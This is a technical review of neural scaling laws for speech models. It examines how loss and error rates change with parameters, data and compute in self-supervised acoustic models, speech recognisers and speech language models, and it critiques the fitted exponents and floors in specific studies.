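# Scaling laws for speech models: what has and has not been established

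## What is a scaling law, and what gets scaled in a speech model?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. These resources are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, and the compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. To find a scaling law, researchers train models at different scales, measure each model's error and fit a curve to the results. If the curve holds outside the measured range, they can use it to estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it.

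The best-known scaling laws concern language models trained on text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) described the basic pattern, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revised its practical advice. Speech researchers copied both studies, including their formulas, and the first scaling law for speech, by Droppo and Elibol, appeared in 2021. Applying the text methods to speech is not entirely straightforward, because "speech model" covers several quite different kinds of model and the size of a recording depends on the unit used to measure it. The same hour of talk can be 12,000 text tokens (words or fragments of words) or 360,000 speech units.

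### What goes in and what comes out

A self-supervised acoustic model learns from recordings that have no transcripts. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical one. A stack of filters turns the raw waveform into one vector, or frame, for every 20 milliseconds. Training hides spans of ten frames, and the network predicts from the surrounding audio which of a few hundred sound clusters each hidden frame belongs to. An algorithm forms the clusters by grouping similar frames, so the training needs no human labels.

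HuBERT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, averaged over all its guesses. A model that always gave the right cluster a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would score zero. The useful output is the internal vector for each frame, not the guesses. Engineers feed this vector to a small add-on network, or adapt it further with some transcribed speech. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also describes acoustic models that reconstruct the signal and others that pick the true frame out from among decoys, so the losses of two acoustic models may not measure the same thing.

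A recogniser turns speech into text and needs transcripts to learn from. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) presented one such system, Whisper, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Its input is a spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An encoder processes the spectrogram, and a decoder writes the transcript one text token at a time. The loss is again a cross-entropy, this time on the next text token. Whisper models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters and were trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) scaled much the same design to 18 billion parameters and added a loss term that scores text predicted directly from the encoder's output.

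A speech language model continues speech, much as a text language model continues text. *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) describes the pioneering textless system, which has three separately trained parts: an encoder that converts sound into a string of discrete speech units, a language model that predicts the next unit, and a synthesiser that turns units back into sound. Scaling studies vary the language model, whose loss is the cross-entropy on the next unit. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main types of unit: phonetic tokens, which come from clustering the features of an acoustic model and mostly capture what someone said, and codec tokens, which come from audio compression and also preserve the speaker's voice and the room's acoustics.

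All of these losses are cross-entropies, but their values cannot be compared directly. Lakhotia and colleagues point out that likelihood scores depend in an unknown way on the number, duration and distribution of the units, so the scores cannot be used to compare models with different units. A falling loss curve is still informative within a single set-up.

### Counting audio

Speech corpora are measured in hours, but scaling formulas use tokens, and the number of tokens per second of speech varies widely. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 3.32 text tokens per second on LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of 960 hours of English audiobooks. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 4, compared with 100 codec tokens per second in their own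 model. The table converts the 960 hours to tokens at several rates.

| What one counts | Per second | In 960 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens in the transcript | 3.3 | 11 million |
| Phonetic units, nominally 25 per second | about 19 | 67 million |
| Frames of 20 milliseconds | 50 | 173 million |
| Codec tokens, eight per frame | 100 | 346 million |

The gap arises because a text token covers a piece of language, however long it takes to say, while a speech unit normally covers a fixed slice of time, even if that slice is silent. At 25 units per second, each slice lasts 40 milliseconds, and *VocalNet* (2025) notes that a single phoneme typically needs several of them. Codec tokens increase the count further because each moment needs several tokens, from coarse to fine. Manakul and colleagues, for example, use 12.5 frames per second with eight tokens in each. The 67 million in the second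 row is the count that Cuervo and Marxer (2024) give for LibriSpeech in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*. It works out at 19 units per second, fewer than the 25 their encoder produces, probably because identical neighbouring units were merged into one, as is common.

The conversion also shows how little language there is in a lot of audio. At 3.3 text tokens per second, Whisper's 680,000 hours hold the equivalent of about 8 billion text tokens. Chinchilla, the text model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022, used 1.4 trillion, some 170 times as many. (The rate comes from English audiobooks and Whisper's data are multilingual, so this is only a rough figure.)

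### Word error rate

Users of a speech recogniser care more about mistakes in the transcript than about cross-entropy. The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the speaker said "the ferry leaves the harbour at nine" and the recogniser wrote "the fairy leaves harbour at nine today". One word is wrong (fairy), one is missing (the second "the") and one is added (today), so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. The WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. The character error rate (CER) is calculated in the same way using characters, and suits languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words.

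Radford and colleagues observe that word error rate (WER) penalises harmless differences of style, such as a contraction that the reference transcript splits in two. When they standardised the text before scoring, the WER on several datasets dropped by up to half, with no change to the model. Error rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers standardised the text in the same way.

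### The power law and its floor

The basic scaling law has this form:

L(x) = L_inf + b·x^(−a)

Here x is the quantity that grows (parameters, data or compute) and L is the loss. The constant L_inf is the irreducible loss, which remains even at unlimited scale because even a perfect model cannot always predict a speaker's next word. The constant b sets the height of the curve above L_inf, and a, the scaling exponent, sets how fast that height shrinks as x grows. On logarithmic axes, L − L_inf plotted against x is a straight line with slope −a.

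Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 2.0, and x becomes ten times larger. With an exponent of 0.05, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks to 89%, and the loss falls to 2.89. With an exponent of 0.2, that part shrinks to 63%, and the loss falls to 2.63. Halving the part above the floor takes 32 times the resources at an exponent of 0.2 and about a million times at 0.05.

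Loss falls relatively slowly as text models are scaled up. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, each when the other resources were not limiting the model. Doubling the parameters therefore reduced the loss to 95% of its previous value. Their laws have no floor, though they noted that the curves must eventually flatten. Chen and colleagues also fit the WER of speech recognisers with a power law without a floor, which can hold only over a limited range, if only because reference transcripts contain mistakes.

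Leaving out the floor causes an error that is small near the fitted points and grows as the curve is extrapolated. In the example with exponent 0.2, a power law without a floor, fitted to the losses 3.0 and 2.63, predicts a loss of 2.31 at a hundred times the original scale, where the true value is 2.40. At ten thousand times the original scale, it predicts 1.77, which is below the floor, while the true value is 2.16.

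### Dividing a compute budget

Model size and data usually grow together, so Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with both:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, the second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Cuervo and Marxer reprint constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for text: E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488, and both exponents 0.35. With these constants, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.87 + 0.37 + 0.37 = 2.61. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would have a predicted loss of 2.24. Increasing the original model's parameters and data tenfold would reduce its predicted loss to 2.20.

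Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. The estimate leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, because this part is small when the context is short relative to the width of the network. Speech makes contexts long, and in Cuervo and Marxer's smallest model, which is 512 wide and reads 2,050 units at a time, the omitted part would add about a third to the estimate by Kaplan's formula. The estimate is even rougher for a recogniser, because the encoder processes audio frames and the decoder processes text tokens, so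 no single D describes both.

With a fixed compute budget C, a larger model has to be trained on less data. To find the best split between model size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, setting the number of tokens so that every run used the same compute. Plotting final loss against model size for one budget gives a U-shaped isoFLOP curve. For example, with the constants above and a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the predicted loss is 2.70 for 250 million parameters on 80 billion tokens, 2.61 for 1 billion on 20 billion, and 2.70 again for 4 billion on 5 billion. Loss is higher at both ends because the small model lacks capacity and the large one is trained on too little data. A parabola fitted to the measured points gives the compute-optimal size for each budget, and a power law fitted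 to the nine optimal sizes shows how the optimum changes with compute.

For text, the optimal model size grew as C^0.49 and the optimal amount of data as C^0.51, so ten times the compute should go toward roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps over the course of a run. The earlier study had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. This disagreement between two careful groups is a reason for some caution about any single set of exponents.

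*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the 2022 fit from a partial reconstruction of the data. Manakul and colleagues report that the replication found the estimate behind the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter to be a poor fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) still treats the 2022 runs as the canonical reference, using 245 points that the replicators read off the published figures.

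### Comparison, fit and prediction

Papers on speech make claims of very different strength under the word "scaling", and it helps to give them separate names.

A *comparison* is the claim that a bigger model did better. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, tested 33 models on a benchmark of 15 speech tasks and report that scaling up improved results on all of them. This finding doesn't give an estimate of how much the next doubling would help. Comparisons can also easily mix the effect of size with other causes. The smallest HuBERT model was trained on 960 hours of audio and the two larger ones on 60,000, so only the comparison between the larger two isolates the effect of size to any degree.

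A *fit* is a curve that passes close to the measured points. Chen and colleagues fitted one curve per language to recognisers of different sizes and found an R² of about 0.95, meaning that the curve accounts for about 95% of the variation in the error rates. Unlike a comparison, a fit yields an exponent. However, a close fit is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a curve with two free constants will follow almost any handful of steadily falling points. The floorless curve in the earlier example matched its two points exactly but was wrong elsewhere.

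A *prediction* concerns a run that was not used to fit the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues made one when they calculated that Gopher, a text model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its compute budget. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, more data and the same compute, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. This confirmed which model would do better, but not by how much, and they had only two comparable runs at that scale. In speech, Manakul and colleagues fitted their curves to 64 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and then checked them against models trained with up to 40 times more compute. Such checks are the hardest test of a scaling law. They are even harder for abilities that only larger models show, which the literature calls emergent, because there is no trend to extend when every small model scores at chance.

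## Do self-supervised acoustic models follow a power law?

In 2021 two researchers at Amazon Alexa found that the training loss of self-supervised acoustic models follows a power law with a floor as model size and the amount of audio increase, each over a roughly 170-fold range. The loss measures how well a model predicts the sound spectrum. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a formula relating that loss to word error rate.

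### Amazon's acoustic models

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) used 23,000 hours of untranscribed English commands and queries that people had spoken to devices in their homes. The corpus is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, though Droppo and Elibol expect similar recordings to behave the same way.

The input is a spectrogram like Whisper's, with 64 frequency bands and one frame every 10 milliseconds. The network reads the frames up to the present and predicts ten consecutive frames, starting with the current one and ending 90 milliseconds ahead. The training loss is L1, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. Unlike the cross-entropy losses of HuBERT and Whisper, it doesn't involve probabilities.

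Droppo and Elibol built the network both as an LSTM, which reads frames in order and carries a running memory, and as a Transformer, which uses attention to look back at earlier frames. They widened the Transformer by 64 units for every layer they added. By their formula for counting parameters, a 2-layer model has about 0.4 million and an 11-layer model about 66 million, far fewer than the multi-billion-parameter encoders that came later. In the main experiment, they trained 21 Transformers with 2 to 11 layers on 134 to 23,000 hours of audio. Each run stopped when the loss on held-out audio began to rise or after 1.5 million updates.

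For models short of data, Droppo and Elibol give the law

L(D) = L_inf + (D_C/D)^α_D

where D is hours of audio, α_D = 0.01946, D_C = 7.35 × 10⁻²³ hours and the floor L_inf is 0.316. The law for models short of parameters has the same form and the same floor, with α_N = 0.01601 and N_C = 9.41 × 10⁻²⁵.

These exponents are so small that a 5% reduction requires 14 times the data (solving r^(−0.01946) = 0.95 gives r = 14.0) or 24.6 times the parameters (using 0.01601 instead). Both figures agree with the paper's. The ratio of the exponents implies that, when the two grow together, each doubling of the parameters requires 1.77 times the audio.

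### What "5% less loss" means

The printed law, however, does not match the plots in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. At 1,000 hours the term (D_C/D)^α_D equals 0.324, and adding the floor of 0.316 gives a loss of 0.64, but the plots show nothing near that value. The axis for the 21 Transformers runs from 0.305 to 0.345.

The paper's second formula, which covers limited data and limited parameters at once, fits much better:

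L(N, D) = [L_inf^(1/α) + (N_C/N)^(α_N/α) + (D_C/D)^(α_D/α)]^α

Here α is 0.01363, so 1/α is about 73. The formula raises each of three candidate losses to the 73rd power, adds them and takes the 73rd root. Because the power is so high, the result is only slightly above the largest candidate. For the 11-layer model at 1,000 hours, the candidates are 0.316 (the floor), 0.309 (the limit set by model size) and 0.324 (the limit set by data), and the formula gives 0.325. The table compares the two formulas for that model, using the printed constants.

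| Hours of audio | Additive formula | Joint formula |
|---|---|---|
| 134 | 0.653 | 0.337 |
| 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.325 |
| 23,000 | 0.621 | 0.317 |

The constants evidently belong to the joint formula. (Even that match is imperfect. For 180 hours, the smallest training set in a separate series of data-limited runs, the joint formula gives 0.335, while the labels on that series' plot stop at 0.326.)

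The exponents mean different things in the two formulas. In the additive formula, 14 times the data would remove 5% of the loss above the floor. In the joint formula, the 5% refers to the total loss, because the loss of a data-limited model is roughly (D_C/D)^α_D, with no floor added.

The 5% figure also applies only while data is the bottleneck, which for the 11-layer model means below about 1,000 hours. Increasing the data 14-fold from 134 hours lowers that model's predicted loss by 4.5%. Another 14-fold increase lowers it by only 1.5%, because the loss is by then close to its floor. From 1,000 hours, no amount of extra data can lower the predicted loss by 5%, since that would take it from 0.325 to 0.309, which is below the floor.

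Droppo and Elibol call their power-law fit good but report no error or R² for it. The total loss also changes so little that other curves would probably fit as well. With an exponent of 0.0195, a power law over a hundredfold range of data differs from a plain logarithm by at most about 0.1% of the loss. The experiment establishes a smooth, slow improvement that flattens, and a formula that summarises it within the measured range. The formula is a fit in the sense of the previous section, because no larger run was held out to test it.

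### Compute, and a different floor

In a further set of runs, Droppo and Elibol measured the loss against compute. They stopped each model after 300,000 updates, less than one full pass over the audio, and drew a curve along the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. The additive form does describe these plots, with a floor of 0.306 for both kinds of network plus a power law with exponent 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer.

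According to the paper, doubling the compute reduces the "objective function" by 10.9% for the LSTM and 12.7% for the Transformer, and halving the objective takes 63.5 and 33.7 times the compute. The arithmetic is correct, but these figures can apply only to the part of the loss above the floor. Half of a total loss of 0.326 would be 0.163, far below the floor in the same formula. For a Transformer with a total loss of 0.326, only 0.020 is above the floor, so doubling the compute lowers the total to about 0.323, a reduction of less than 1%.

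The compute exponents therefore look ten times larger than the data and parameter exponents mainly because they measure a different quantity. The Transformer's 0.197 corresponds to about 0.012 when expressed as a change in total loss at that point on the curve.

The two floors, 0.306 and 0.316, are a more serious difficulty than their closeness suggests. Droppo and Elibol suspect that the true values are identical and blame limited precision. But for a model with a loss of 0.326, the choice between them decides whether 0.020 or 0.010 remains to be gained. (Whether the floor belongs to the recordings or to the model is a separate question.)

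The compute exponents may also be unreliable, because Droppo and Elibol took their points from checkpoints along runs that all followed one learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues later blamed this practice for misleading results in text. The qualitative findings are probably more reliable. Larger models had lower loss after the same number of updates, and stopping a large model early used compute more efficiently than training a small one to the end. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the Transformer improved more as it got larger.

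### Mockingjay: falling loss, flattening accuracy

Droppo and Elibol also worked on a second study that year, which did examine what the features are useful for. In *Scaling Effect of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pu, Yang and colleagues (2021) scaled Mockingjay, a Transformer that reconstructs spectrum frames from the audio on both sides of them. They trained 42 versions on 360 hours of LibriSpeech, with 1 to 6 layers and widths of 12 to 768 units. The models had between 1,728 and 42 million parameters, a range of more than four orders of magnitude.

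The L1 loss roughly followed L = (1778/N)^0.2, with no floor. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 13%, compared with about 1% under Droppo and Elibol's exponent. The tasks differ enough to explain much of the gap. Mockingjay's training hides only 15% of frames, but the loss includes the error on all of them, so the model can lower it considerably by copying the frames it can see. A network 12 units wide may struggle even with copying. The exponent of 0.2 is therefore a poor guide to how much more models learn about speech as they grow. The points also scattered around the line, which Pu and colleagues attributed to randomness in training and to models that were too wide for their depth.

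Pu and colleagues then froze each model and trained small classifiers on its features, one to recognise speakers and one to identify phonemes. Accuracy on both tasks rose with model size but levelled off among the largest models, and did not follow a power law. They suspect that the 360 hours of training audio had become the bottleneck, but they did not test this.

Part of the flattening comes from the choice of measure. The study plotted the logarithm of accuracy, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the line must flatten once models get good enough. The logarithm of the error rate has no such limit, and plotting it would have been a fairer test. Still, the result shows that a steady fall in spectral loss need not bring an equally steady gain in downstream performance. Size helped most clearly when labels were scarce. With 3.6 hours of labelled speech instead of 360, the large models still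 identified about 60% of phonemes correctly.

### Holding the budget fixed

Pu and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the larger models also used more compute. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Efficient Training of Self-Supervised Speech Foundation Models on a Compute Budget* and held compute constant instead. They trained every model on 960 hours of LibriSpeech using 1.33 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about three days on two GPUs. With that much compute, a model with 6 million parameters could go through the audio almost 25 times, and one with 317 million only about three times.

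They repeated the experiment with three training tasks, using the same building blocks: HuBERT, which predicts sound clusters; wav2vec 2.0, which picks the true frame from among decoys; and TERA, which reconstructs the spectrum much as Mockingjay does. All three gave U-shaped curves with the best results at about 40 million parameters. The neighbouring sizes were 20 and 95 million, so the optimum is known only roughly. For HuBERT, the 20-million model had a slightly lower WER than the 40-million one, 14.6% against 14.8%. A single compute budget gives one isoFLOP curve, and it would take several to find how the best size grows with compute.

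The study also shows a weakness in using parameter count to measure model size. At about 20 million parameters, a HuBERT model with three wide layers had a WER of 19.4%, while one with twelve narrow layers had a WER of 14.6%. The model's shape mattered more than its training task. Any scaling law in N therefore assumes a rule for how depth and width change as the model grows.

To test the effect of data, Liu and colleagues trained the narrow wav2vec 2.0 model on 1, 10, 100 and 960 hours, repeating the smaller sets more often so that compute stayed the same. The WER was 39.6%, 23.9%, 18.7% and 17.0%, respectively. A power law without a floor would have the same exponent throughout, but here the exponent falls from 0.22 between 1 and 10 hours to 0.11 between 10 and 100, and 0.04 between 100 and 960. With model and compute fixed, the amount of audio soon stops being the bottleneck.

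Repetition does less harm than the one-hour result suggests. In *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, Vaessen and van Leeuwen (2024) trained the same model (wav2vec 2.0 with about 95 million parameters) on the same corpus (LibriSpeech) with batch sizes from 87.5 seconds to 80 minutes of audio per update. Over 400,000 updates, the model processed between 9,000 and almost 500,000 hours of audio, so the largest batches repeated the same recordings more than 500 times.

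Larger batches gave better models, but the gains shrank as batch size grew. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech, the WER was 61% for 5-minute batches, 50% for 10, 47% for 20 and 45% for 40. Vaessen and van Leeuwen then compared checkpoints that had processed the same amount of audio with different batch sizes, such as 150-second batches for 400,000 updates and 20-minute batches for 50,000, and found almost the same error rates. For a model of fixed size, the total audio processed is nearly proportional to compute, so plotting error against it gives an approximate compute curve. This curve bends in the same way as the data curve of Liu and colleagues, but neither group fitted a law to its results.

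### From spectral loss to words

Droppo and Elibol wrote that they had "implicitly assumed" lower L1 loss to be desirable, and left its relation to practical tasks to future work. That assumption is unsafe because the L1 loss counts an error in the hum of a kitchen fan as much as an equally large error in a consonant, and a recogniser needs only the consonant. Most of their models' loss was also a floor that scaling could not lower. The whole benefit of scale was in the remaining few hundredths, and the curve does not show how much of that improvement involved words. Predicting WER from their law would require a second curve relating WER to loss. Depending on the shape of that curve, WER could improve faster than the loss, more slowly, or not at all.

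There is some evidence that such a curve exists. In their compute-budget experiment, Liu and colleagues found that pre-training loss and WER followed similar U-shapes as model size changed, including for TERA, whose loss is spectral. But they compared only a few sizes at one budget and gave no formula.

Pre-training loss does not reliably predict word error rate (WER) across different training set-ups. In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with BEST-RQ, a method in which the network predicts labels that a fixed random projection assigns to the audio. They varied the batch size and the share of audio hidden during training. On LibriSpeech, the correlation between pre-training loss and WER lay between −0.17 and −0.33, so models with a higher loss tended, if anything, to make slightly fewer errors. This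 is because hiding more of the audio makes the task harder, which raises the loss, but also forces the model to learn more from context. The experiment did not vary model size, so loss could still predict WER well for a single recipe at different scales.

A better indicator in that study was the effective rank of the features, which measures roughly how many independent directions the internal vectors occupy. Its value a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of −0.90 with the final WER on LibriSpeech. The correlation nearly disappeared on Basque speech, perhaps because the finished models scored within 2.8 points of one another.

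Other recent work measures how WER, rather than loss, changes with the amount of audio. *GigaAM* (Kutsakov, Maximenko and colleagues, 2025) pre-trained Russian models on 1,000 to 100,000 hours and found almost no change in WER above 6,000 hours. But the training targets came from an existing recogniser, so the models were partly copying a system already trained on transcripts, which may be why so little audio was enough.

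*A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Whetten, Parcollet et al., 2026) used no such teacher and still found small gains. For a BEST-RQ model of about 100 million parameters trained for a fixed number of updates, increasing the data from 2,500 to 25,200 hours of English lowered the WER from 19.4% to 18.1%. Keeping only the longest half of the recordings in the larger set lowered it further, to 17.8%. A formula in which D is only the number of hours would have predicted that discarding half of them would reduce accuracy.

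The existing fits for practical performance concern audio in general. *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapted Droppo and Elibol's joint formula to the average score on 16 classification tasks covering speech, music and other sounds. Scores levelled off at about 2,000 hours of audio and 100 million parameters, and the tasks did not include transcription. *LAION-Audio-XL* (November 2026) fitted error on an audio benchmark as a function of compute, using only runs below 10²⁰ FLOPs, and predicted the benchmark scores of the larger runs with an average error of 0.64 points. Its models learn to match audio with text descriptions, so they are not self-supervised in the sense used here.

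## Have billions of parameters paid off in speech encoders and recognisers?

Between 2021 and 2025, Google and Meta trained speech encoders and recognisers with up to 10 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, growing a model to about 1 billion parameters clearly reduced its errors. Growing it further, to 7–10 billion, had mixed results. It cut errors by 31% in one of Meta's tests and raised them by 10% in another. None of the papers on these models gives a formula relating error to size. Several teams also changed the amount of training along with the size, so such percentages do not always isolate the effect of parameters.

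### From XLS-R to Omnilingual ASR

Meta's XLS-R (2021) is a family of wav2vec 2.0 encoders with 0.3, 1 and 2 billion parameters, all trained on the same 436,000 hours of audio in 128 languages. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues scaled the same design to 7 billion parameters to test whether encoders stop benefiting from more parameters at about 2 billion. They trained encoders of four sizes on 4.3 million hours of audio and used them to build recognisers for more than 1,600 languages.

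To compare the encoders directly, they added a single character-prediction layer to each and fine-tuned all of them on the same transcribed speech. The table gives the resulting character error rates in per cent.

| Test set | XLS-R 0.3B | XLS-R 1B | XLS-R 2B | Omnilingual 0.3B | Omnilingual 1B | Omnilingual 3B | Omnilingual 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS (audiobooks, 8 languages) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
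| FLEURS (102 languages) | 14.6 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| MMS-Lab (over 1,000 languages) | 12.6 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 24.0 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Omnilingual corpus (spontaneous speech) | 30.3 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 20.8 |

On FLEURS, the error rate of the Omnilingual encoders fell by 26% when they grew from 0.3 to 1 billion parameters, by 10% from 1 to 3 billion and by 6% from 3 to 7 billion. The last step is a smaller proportional increase than the others, because the exact sizes are 0.32, 0.97, 3.05 and 6.49 billion. The reduction per doubling dropped from 17% in the first step to 6% in each of the next two. Going from 1 to 7 billion parameters reduced errors by 31% on MMS-Lab, 19% on MLS, 16% on FLEURS, 14% on the Omnilingual corpus and only 4% on Common Voice.

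Some of that gain probably comes from training on more audio. Every encoder made one million updates, but the batches held 6 hours of audio for the smallest model, 5.7 for the 1-billion model, 8.5 for the 3-billion and 17.6 for the 7-billion. The largest model therefore processed about three times as much audio as the 1-billion one. Vaessen and van Leeuwen found, with a much smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, that error depends heavily on the total audio processed. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times audio, the 3-billion and 7-billion models each used between four and five times as much compute as the next smaller model. Only the comparison between the 0.3-billion and 1-billion models comes close to isolating the effect of size.

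XLS-R levelled off earlier. Increasing it from 1 to 2 billion parameters cut errors on MMS-Lab by 24%, but made little difference on FLEURS and slightly raised the error rate on MLS and Common Voice. It may have had too little training audio to benefit from the extra parameters. The 1-billion-parameter Omnilingual encoder, trained on ten times the audio and many more languages, beat the 2-billion-parameter XLS-R on every test set except MLS.

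### What else moved the error rate

Keren and colleagues also built stronger recognisers by joining each encoder to a Transformer decoder with 1.2 billion parameters. On the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper covers, the recognisers had character error rates of 7.8%, 6.6%, 6.2% and 5.6%, from the smallest encoder to the largest. In the same order, they beat Whisper's large-v3 model in 46, 55, 57 and 65 of the 81 languages. On Common Voice, the rates were 7.1%, 6.5%, 6.6% and 6.4%, so they barely changed after the first increase in encoder size.

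Telling the recogniser which language and script to expect made a much larger difference on that corpus. In a separate test of one model, it lowered the error rate on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%. Without this information, the model sometimes wrote an utterance in the wrong script, which makes nearly every character an error. A larger encoder and a language code can both reduce such mistakes, but the language code requires almost no extra computation.

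Translation into English improved more steadily with size. The average BLEU score on the same 81 languages rose from 19.1 with the 1-billion-parameter encoder to 22.1 with the 3-billion and 23.5 with the 7-billion. SeamlessM4T Large, an earlier Meta model with 2.3 billion parameters in total, still scored higher, at 24.0. Its decoder had already been trained to translate text, while the Omnilingual decoder was trained from scratch.

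Fine-tuning for a single language could also make up for a recogniser's smaller size. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned separate recognisers for 11 languages, each with 5 to 10 hours of transcribed speech. The 0.3-billion-parameter recognisers had lower error rates than the general 7-billion-parameter one in six of the languages.

In the same experiment, the benefit of size depended on the training recipe. When training started from a recogniser already trained on all the languages and ran for 5,000 further updates, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion one in nine of the 11 languages. When training started from the self-supervised encoder and ran for 30,000 updates, the larger model did better in all 11.

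### BigSSL and the value of scarce transcripts

Four years earlier, in *BigSSL*, Zhang, Park and colleagues at Google (2021) had pre-trained encoders with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters on about 900,000 hours of YouTube audio. The encoders were Conformers, which are Transformers with added convolution layers, and the pre-training method was again wav2vec 2.0. The team then fine-tuned the encoders on 100, 1,000 or all 34,000 hours of transcribed English queries to Google's Voice Search.

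With 1,000 hours of transcripts, the word error rate was 6.5% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 6.2% for the 1-billion and 5.5% for the 8-billion. That is a 15% relative reduction for 13 times the parameters, or about 4% per doubling. With 100 hours, the rate was 9.4% for the 1-billion model and 8.8% for the 8-billion. Adding a text language model brought the 8-billion model trained on 1,000 hours down to 5.0%, close to the 4.8% that the best earlier system had reached with the full set. The practical benefit at this scale was a large reduction in the amount of human transcription needed.

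Zhang and colleagues report that the gains from model size and pre-training shrink as the amount of transcribed speech grows, though they were still worthwhile at 34,000 hours. When models were trained on those 34,000 hours without pre-training, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on the 0.6-billion one, but the 8-billion model failed to converge.

This comparison is no better controlled than Omnilingual's, but it is probably biased in the opposite direction, against the largest model. The two smaller models were trained for ten passes over the pre-training audio. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained for only four, with a smaller batch and a tenth of the peak learning rate. More training might have widened the largest model's lead.

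The 8-billion-parameter encoder was less useful for tasks other than transcription. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of each frozen encoder to identify speakers, emotions, languages and other properties of a recording. Among the three sizes with the same type of attention, the largest came last on five of eight tasks. It classified 90.1% of spoken commands correctly, compared with 96.3% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Its shorter pre-training may be the cause here too, since the experiment did not separate the effect of pre-training length from that of size.

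### Google's 15-language recogniser

The recognisers discussed so far depend on self-supervised pre-training. In *Scaling End-to-End Models for Large-Scale Multilingual ASR*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2021) trained theirs without it, on 359,200 hours of human-transcribed Voice Search queries in 15 languages and regional varieties. Each had at least 7,600 hours, so none was short of data.

The motive for scaling up multilingual recognisers was a known weakness. Pooling languages usually helps those with little data but hurts those with plenty, because all the languages share the model's capacity. Separate recognisers of about 140 million parameters had an average word error rate of 9.29%. A single shared model of 220 million parameters did slightly worse, at 9.43%. With 500 million parameters, the shared model did slightly better than the separate ones, at 9.26%, and with 1 billion it reached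 9.07%.

The 10-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 9.04%. It made 0.3% fewer errors than the 1-billion-parameter model, a difference small enough to be noise. Li and colleagues call the gain marginal and suggest that the spare capacity would be useful for adding languages. However, they then extended the 1-billion-parameter model to 32 languages, not the larger one.

Other choices affected accuracy far more than the last nine billion parameters. At 220 million parameters, replacing an LSTM encoder with a Conformer lowered the word error rate from 11.86% to 9.43%. The team also compared eight ways of allocating 1 billion parameters to depth or width in the encoder or decoder. After 200,000 updates, error rates ranged from 10.05% to 10.48%, and two of the eight models were no better than a smaller baseline at 10.36%. The model with the lowest training loss, which had a very deep decoder,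 did not have the lowest word error rate, so loss was an imperfect guide to accuracy here too.

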